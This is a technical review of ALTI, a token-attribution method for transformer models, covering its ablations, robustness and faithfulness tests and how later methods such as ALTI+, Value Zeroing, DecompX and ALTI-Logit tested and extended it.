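ALTI differs from rollout in several ways, and the ablations help separate their effects. For BERT on SST-2, comprehensiveness rises from 0.074 with attention weights to 0.134 with norms, 0.300 with Euclidean distance to the output, and 0.317 with Manhattan distance. About two thirds of the total improvement comes from replacing norms with Euclidean distance. This change improved both measures for every model and dataset, so it is the best-supported part of the method.

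The step still combines two changes, replacing norms with distances and adding a cut-off that leaves some tokens with no credit. Ferrando and colleagues don't report results for distances without the cut-off or norms with it. Some of the gain could come from discarding many small contributions that would otherwise build up in the product of 12 matrices.

Manhattan distance matters less, and its effect varies by model. Compared with Euclidean distance, it raises comprehensiveness by an average of 4% in BERT, 20% in RoBERTa and 15% in DistilBERT. The only exception among the 12 pairs is BERT on agreement, where Euclidean distance scores slightly higher (0.374 against 0.372). Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the advantage is smaller in BERT because its vectors are less anisotropic, but they didn't test this explanation.

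Adding the second layer normalization to ALTI had a negligible effect. Ferrando and colleagues checked this on SST-2 with ten versions of BERT, and saw similar patterns for the other models and datasets. The addition matters more for the norm-based method. GlobEnc is essentially that method with the second normalization added, and for BERT on SST-2 it has a comprehensiveness of 0.174, compared with 0.134 without the addition. On agreement, GlobEnc does worse, with 0.251 compared with 0.273.

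### Ten versions of BERT

A method is robust if it gives similar explanations for models that behave alike. To test this, Ferrando and colleagues compared each method's token rankings across all pairs of ten BERT models that differ only in the random seed for their initial weights. They measured the overlap between the top 25% of tokens with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either. If two models' top five tokens have three in common, the index is 3/7, or 0.43. For two random rankings of a long text, it would be about 0.14. They also calculated rank correlations over all the tokens.

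ALTI's rankings were more alike than those of the gradient methods on both measures. The paper shows these results as distribution plots, without a table of values.

The test comes from *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021). They kept the same pretrained encoder and gave only the layers above it new starting weights. Even so, the overlap for integrated gradients was just 0.53 for BERT on SST-2. The ALTI paper's version of the test is harder because its ten models had different starting weights throughout.

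High overlap is evidence of consistency, but a method can be consistently wrong. One that always ranked tokens from left to right would get a perfect score. Low overlap isn't necessarily a fault. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "moving", two models may both predict a positive review, one relying on "superb" and the other on "moving". A faithful method should then rank the words differently for each model. The test assumes that models with similar predictions work in the same way, but they may not.

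Zafar and colleagues had a second test, which Ferrando and colleagues don't report for ALTI. It compares a trained model with a copy whose classifier has random weights. For plain gradients, the average overlap was 0.69, about the same as the 0.68 between two trained models. ALTI would do even worse, because it uses only the encoder, which is identical in both copies, and so would give exactly the same ranking for both.

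### What deletion can establish

A review with half its words missing is unlike anything in the model's training data, so the predicted probability may fall because evidence was removed or because the remaining text is unfamiliar. In 2023, *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* exploited the difference between full and altered texts to raise the comprehensiveness of a random ranking from 0.05 to 0.65 on a medical dataset, without changing the classifier's accuracy on ordinary texts. Nothing suggests that ALTI benefits from a trick like this, but the result means that a high score isn't sufficient evidence of a good explanation.

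Ferrando and colleagues chose the two measures by drawing on *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022), which compared six measures of faithfulness. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were the best at scoring real explanation methods above random rankings. This is an easy test, and passing it doesn't show that a measure can rank two good methods correctly. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) found that normalized versions of the two measures don't reliably pass it. Normalized comprehensiveness scored the real ranking higher in 39% of cases and normalized sufficiency did so in 35%, although the calculation counts ties as failures.

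The method of removing words can also affect how well an explanation scores. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other examples. They then counted how often the explanation did better than a random choice of the same number of tokens. For a Llama 3.2 model judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention beat the random choice 86% of the time with deletion but only 43% with replacement. Gradients beat it 83% of the time with replacement. Most of their comparisons showed smaller differences, and switching between deletion and replacement moved attention across their threshold for positive evidence in 5 of 28 cases. ALTI led its rivals on every dataset, so deletion probably doesn't explain its whole lead, but the 2022 experiments did not include a test with replacement.

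Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated faithfulness only through these two measures, and that ALTI ignores the classifier, so its ranking is the same for every class. This should put ALTI at a disadvantage in deletion tests, which track the probability of one class. If a mostly positive review contains a complaint, removing the complaint should raise the probability of "positive", but ALTI may rank the complaint's words near the top because they contribute to the final vector.

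ALTI did well anyway, perhaps because training on sentiment leaves the final vector with little besides evidence about sentiment. The agreement results fit this guess. The models had no extra training for that task, and the vector at the masked position has to support predicting any word in the vocabulary. ALTI's gain over integrated gradients in comprehensiveness is smallest on the agreement dataset for all three models (18% for BERT, 7% for RoBERTa and 3% for DistilBERT). The tasks differ in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence that ALTI works best when a model's final vector serves a single narrow purpose.

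## How later work tested and changed the method, 2022–2026

Later work applied the distance score to models that generate text, tested it in ways other than deletion, and replaced much of the rest of the method.

### Translation models

ALTI+, which Ferrando and colleagues presented at the same conference as ALTI, covers translation models. These models draw on the source sentence and the target prefix, which is the part of the translation already produced. Each layer of the decoder, which writes the translation, first mixes the prefix tokens with one another through self-attention. It then takes in the source through cross-attention, in which a position in the translation attends to the encoder's final vectors. The residual connection around cross-attention carries everything that came from the prefix.

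ALTI+ treats that residual vector as one more term in the sum. It scores the residual by distance, alongside the transformed vectors of the source tokens, and divides its share among the prefix tokens according to their self-attention scores. If the residual gets 0.6 of a layer's output and one prefix token supplied half of the residual, that token gets 0.3. The credit for source words then builds up through the decoder as

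$$R^l = S^l C^{\text{enc}} + P^l R^{l-1}.$$

Here $S^l$ holds layer $l$'s shares for the encoder's vectors, $P^l$ holds its shares for the prefix positions, and $C^{\text{enc}}$ is ALTI's ordinary product for the encoder. The term $S^l C^{\text{enc}}$ is source information that enters at layer $l$, and $P^l R^{l-1}$ is source information that earlier layers already put into the prefix vectors.

Ferrando and colleagues checked the scores against human word alignments for 508 German-English sentence pairs. They used the cross-attention in the second-to-last layer of a six-layer model, where alignments tend to be clearest. The error rate was 38.8% for ALTI's contributions, 41.4% for vector norms, 42.5% for whole-block norms and 47.7% for attention weights. This ranking matches the 2022 deletion results, but ALTI's lead over vector norms is only about twice the standard deviation across five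 training runs (1.3 to 1.4 points). Agreement with human alignments also does not establish faithfulness, because a model may use words that no annotator would link.

Much of the difference between ALTI and attention weights comes from the token that ends the source sentence, which gets large weights but almost no ALTI share. Ferrando and colleagues found that the more weight it gets, the larger the residual's share, and concluded that the model skips the source and relies on the prefix by attending to this token. Some of that correlation is automatic because the token's value vectors are nearly zero, so more weight on it shortens the attention output and increases the residual's share.

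Because the source and prefix shares add up to 1, ALTI+ can also show when a translation is no longer based on its source. Ferrando and colleagues induced such hallucinations by inserting an "unknown" token into the prefix, and the source's share fell sharply. The source's share was also lower in translations from English into Zulu and Xhosa than in the opposite direction.

### Zeroing a token's value vectors

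Value Zeroing, introduced in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, replaces the distance score with an intervention on the layer. To measure how much position $i$ draws on token $j$, the method sets token $j$'s value vectors to zero in every head and runs the rest of the layer, including the feed-forward network. The score is the cosine distance between the new and original output vectors at $i$. The queries and keys stay the same, so the attention weights don't shift onto other tokens as they would if token $j$ were deleted. The method requires a separate calculation for every token in every layer.

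Mohebbi and colleagues tested Value Zeroing and ALTI on sentences such as "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", in which one cue word ("pictures") determines what fits the blank. For each layer of BERT, they measured the share of each method's score at the blank that went to the cue. They also measured how well a separate classifier, called a probe, could tell from the vector at the blank whether the missing word was singular or plural. They reasoned that if the scores are right, these two measures should rise and fall together across layers. The rank correlation between them was 0.65 for Value Zeroing in the original BERT and 0.64 in a version fine-tuned on the task, compared with −0.01 and −0.12 for ALTI without rollout.

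This is weaker evidence against ALTI than it looks. The probe's accuracy depends on everything the vector has accumulated up to that layer, while ALTI's score for a layer describes what that layer's attention block did. If a layer adds nothing about the cue, the probe is still as accurate as before. Because the probe improved steadily with depth, any score that also grows with depth will correlate positively with its accuracy. Gradient methods, whose scores for the cue shrink with depth, had correlations between −0.77 and −1.00.

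The other test is fairer to ALTI because it uses rollout. Mohebbi and colleagues blanked out one word at a time, recorded the fall in the probability of the right answer, and correlated these falls with each method's scores:

| Method, with rollout | Original BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Norms, attention alone | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
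| Norms, whole attention block | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |

ALTI and whole-block norms start from the same transformed vectors and combine layers by the same multiplication, so the difference in their results supports the switch from length to distance. This evidence comes from a different group and a different kind of test. But the simplest norms, which ignore the residual connection, do about as well as ALTI here, and none of the correlations is strong.

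In *DecompX*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) object that removing one word at a time misses interactions between words. In "The movie was great and amusing", removing either adjective leaves the predicted sentiment unchanged, so both look unimportant. This is a good objection for film reviews, but it is weaker for the agreement sentences, which Mohebbi and colleagues chose because a single cue determines the answer. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues also report that Value Zeroing with rollout did poorly in their masking tests on RoBERTa, though they acknowledge that differences in set-up may have contributed.

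### Carrying whole vectors through the network

Modarressi and colleagues, who had developed GlobEnc, criticized both that method and ALTI for leaving out the feed-forward network, reducing each vector to a single number between layers, and ignoring the classification head, which turns the final vector into a score for each class.

DecompX keeps the vectors. At every layer, it stores the representation at position $i$ as a sum with one vector per input token,

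$$x_i^{l} = \sum_k x_{i\leftarrow k}^{l},$$

and passes each of these vectors through the next layer separately. The attention block causes little trouble, because with fixed attention weights it is almost entirely linear:

$$z_{i\leftarrow k}^{l} = \sum_h \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^h\, x_{j\leftarrow k}^{l} W_V^h W_O^h.$$

DecompX can account for a value matrix shrinking one token's part of $x_j$ more than another's, which rollout can't do. The biases belong to no token, so DecompX divides each bias among the tokens according to how strongly each token's vector aligns with it.

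The feed-forward network needs an approximation because its activation function is nonlinear. For each entry, DecompX replaces the function with a straight line through zero and the point given by the entry's input and output values. Suppose an entry is 1, made up of 3 from one token and −2 from another, and the activation function turns 1 into 0.84. The line has a slope of 0.84, so the two tokens get 2.52 and −1.68, which add up to the correct 0.84. The total is exact, but another rule could divide it differently between the tokens. DecompX applies the same procedure to the classification head, which gives each token a positive or negative number for each class.

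The main test is like comprehensiveness, but it replaces the top-ranked tokens with BERT's mask token instead of deleting them. These are the average falls in the predicted class's probability for BERT, and larger falls are better. SST-2 is the film-review dataset used in 2022. The task in MNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, in QNLI whether a sentence answers a question, and in HateXplain whether a post is hate speech.

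| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| GlobEnc with feed-forward network | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| DecompX without feed-forward network | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| DecompX without classification head | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

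DecompX beats ALTI by 28% to 51%. The table also includes the test with replacement that the 2022 experiments lacked. In that test, ALTI still beats integrated gradients on SST-2 and HateXplain but loses on MNLI and QNLI, the two tasks with pairs of texts, so its 2022 lead over gradients doesn't extend to every kind of classification. In one MNLI example, ALTI gave a high rank to a phrase that mattered for "contradiction" when the model had predicted "entailment", an error one would expect from a method that ignores the class.

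The last row, which removes the classification head, complicates the case for carrying whole vectors. Without the head, DecompX falls below ALTI on SST-2 and HateXplain, and on SST-2 it also falls below GlobEnc with a feed-forward term, which uses rollout. So on SST-2, DecompX's advantage over ALTI depends on knowing which class the model predicted. But this version has to score each token's final vector by its length, which doesn't show whether a word supports or opposes the prediction. Modarressi and colleagues don't report a version that scores the final vectors by distance, so the ablation doesn't settle whether carrying whole vectors and scoring them ALTI's way would beat ALTI.

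### Explaining one predicted word

A language model makes a new prediction at every step, with tens of thousands of possible words, so a ranking that is the same for every word is of limited use. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, kept ALTI for the layers below and replaced its last step. In models such as GPT-2, each block adds its output to a running total, and the model multiplies the final total by a column of numbers $U_w$ to get the logit of word $w$, its raw score before conversion to a probability. Apart from biases, the logit therefore splits into

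$$\text{logit}_w = x_t^0 U_w + \sum_l o_t^l U_w + \sum_l \sum_j T_{t,j}^l(x_j^{l-1})\, U_w,$$

where $x_t^0$ is the current token's initial vector, $o_t^l$ is the output of the feed-forward network in layer $l$, and the double sum is what each incoming vector adds through attention.

Each vector $x_j^{l-1}$ already mixes information from several input words, so ALTI is used to divide the vector's effect on the logit among them. Suppose one vector adds 8 to the logit of "has" and another subtracts 2. If ALTI attributes 50% of the first vector and 30% of the second to the word "report", then "report" gets a score of $0.5 \times 8 - 0.3 \times 2 = 3.4$. This score, called ALTI-Logit, can be negative. Subtracting each word's score for "have" from its score for "has" shows how much that word contributed to the model's preference between the two.

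Leaving out the ALTI step gives a simpler method, called Logit, which treats every vector as if it still belonged entirely to its own position. Ferrando and colleagues compared the two methods by mean reciprocal rank, which shows how much ALTI's mixing matrices contribute. For each sentence, they divided 1 by the rank of the highest-ranked token in the known evidence, then averaged the results over sentences. For example, ranks of 1, 2 and 4 in three sentences would give $(1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 = 0.58$.

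The mixing matrices raise the score when the evidence is far away but lower it when the evidence is close. In GPT-2 XL, they raise it from 0.418 to 0.625 for sentences where the subject is on average 16 tokens before the verb. For phrases like "that unlucky person", where the evidence ("that") is about two tokens back, they lower it from 0.932 to 0.615. Information about a nearby word may still be mostly in that word's own vector, in which case redistributing the credit moves some of it to the wrong words.

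In translation, switching from the distance score to logits reduced the alignment error from 38.8% to 26.0% for the kind of German-English model used to test ALTI+, and from 36.4% to 27.3% in a multilingual model. These scores use no mixing matrices, so the gain comes from measuring which source word raises the logit of a particular translated word. The new method also has more information, because it is given the correct translation.

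### Distance without rollout

In 2024, Ferrando and Voita instead kept the distance score and dropped the multiplication. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are token representations and whose edges are attention heads, feed-forward networks and residual connections. Starting from the vector that produces the prediction, their algorithm scores the incoming edges by distance, keeps those above a threshold, moves to the nodes at the other end, and repeats. The remaining edges form the routes by which information reached the prediction. They chose ALTI's score partly because it was simple and had worked for detecting hallucinated translations.

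Researchers usually find such routes by patching, which replaces part of the model's internal activity with activity from a contrasting sentence and records the change in the output. Each replacement requires another run of the model. On a standard task with 50 examples, the distance-based algorithm took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated patching method called ACDC. The ACDC time comes from its team's own report, so hardware may account for some of the roughly hundredfold difference.

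The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to ___". In GPT-2 small, the routes consisted largely of attention heads that patching had already identified, plus several that were active whatever the sentence. Those general-purpose heads dropped out once Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for contrasting sentences. The overlap with patching is encouraging, but it does not show whether the routes alone could produce the prediction.

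Without rollout, each edge is scored only relative to the node it enters, however little that node matters to the prediction. With a threshold of 0.04, two successive edges that each score 0.05 are both kept, although rollout would multiply their scores and value the path at 0.0025. The graph shows which connections mattered locally but no longer shows each input token's share of the total.

### From GPT-2 to Llama 3

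*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras et al., 2025) provides the most direct test on newer models, comparing ALTI-Logit with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the logit back through the network, dividing it at each step in proportion to what each number contributed. Like ALTI, it treats attention weights as fixed. A variant, AttnLRP, also passes part of the logit back through the attention weights to the queries and keys that produced them.

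The test used about 29,000 natural sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject. These are the mean reciprocal ranks of the subject:

| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP | AttnLRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.634 | 0.360 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.852 | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.360 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.623 | 0.533 | 0.814 | 0.326 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.557 | 0.622 | 0.764 | 0.326 |

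ALTI-Logit is the best method on GPT-2 but clearly worse than AttnLRP on Llama 3. Arras and colleagues can't explain the reversal, since the models have mostly similar components. Treating attention weights as fixed may be one cause, because AttnLRP is the only one of the three methods that drops this assumption and the only one that does better on Llama 3. But that doesn't explain why dropping it makes results worse on GPT-2. Attention sinks may also contribute. In five example sentences from Llama-3.2-1B, ALTI-Logit gave a lot of credit to the beginning-of-text token, where sinks usually form. Whatever the cause, good results on GPT-2 are poor evidence of how the method will do on a more recent model.

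Arras and colleagues also corrected the benchmark that Ferrando's group had used in 2023, which had marked the first subject in each sentence as the right answer even when the verb belonged to a different subject. With correct labels, ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 small rises from about 0.60 to 0.81. The comparison between Logit and ALTI-Logit over long distances used the faulty labels, so the error affects it too. On a separate set of constructed sentences with a distracting noun, the method with mixing matrices still scores higher, at 0.949 to 0.802 on GPT-2 small, but the subject in those sentences is only about four tokens back.

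### Measuring the residual's share

In 2026, Herasimchyk and colleagues compared three rollout rules and found that measuring attention's share in each layer worked far better than fixing it at one-half or leaving out the residual term. To calculate the share, they average the length of the attention output and the increase in length from adding it to the residual vector, then divide by the length of the sum. For example, if the residual vector has length 10, the attention output has length 4 and their sum has length 11, the average of 4 and 1 is 2.5. Dividing by 11 gives attention a share of about 0.23.

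Herasimchyk and colleagues then compared each rule's profile of influence by position with a gradient-based profile. They measured the discrepancy as the average distance influence would have to move to make the profiles match, as a fraction of the text's length.

The five models with rotary position encoding, which include Qwen3 and other recent models, are the most relevant to ALTI. For these, the study used an adaptation of ALTI's method to score what tokens contribute through attention, and it used the same scores under all three rules. On ordinary web text, the average discrepancy was 0.59 with the residual's share fixed at one-half and 0.11 with measured shares. Rollout therefore gives badly wrong profiles when the residual's share is wrong, even with vector-based scores. ALTI has no fixed constant, but the study did not include ALTI's own residual shares among the three rules, so it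 did not test whether they come close to the measured ones in these models.
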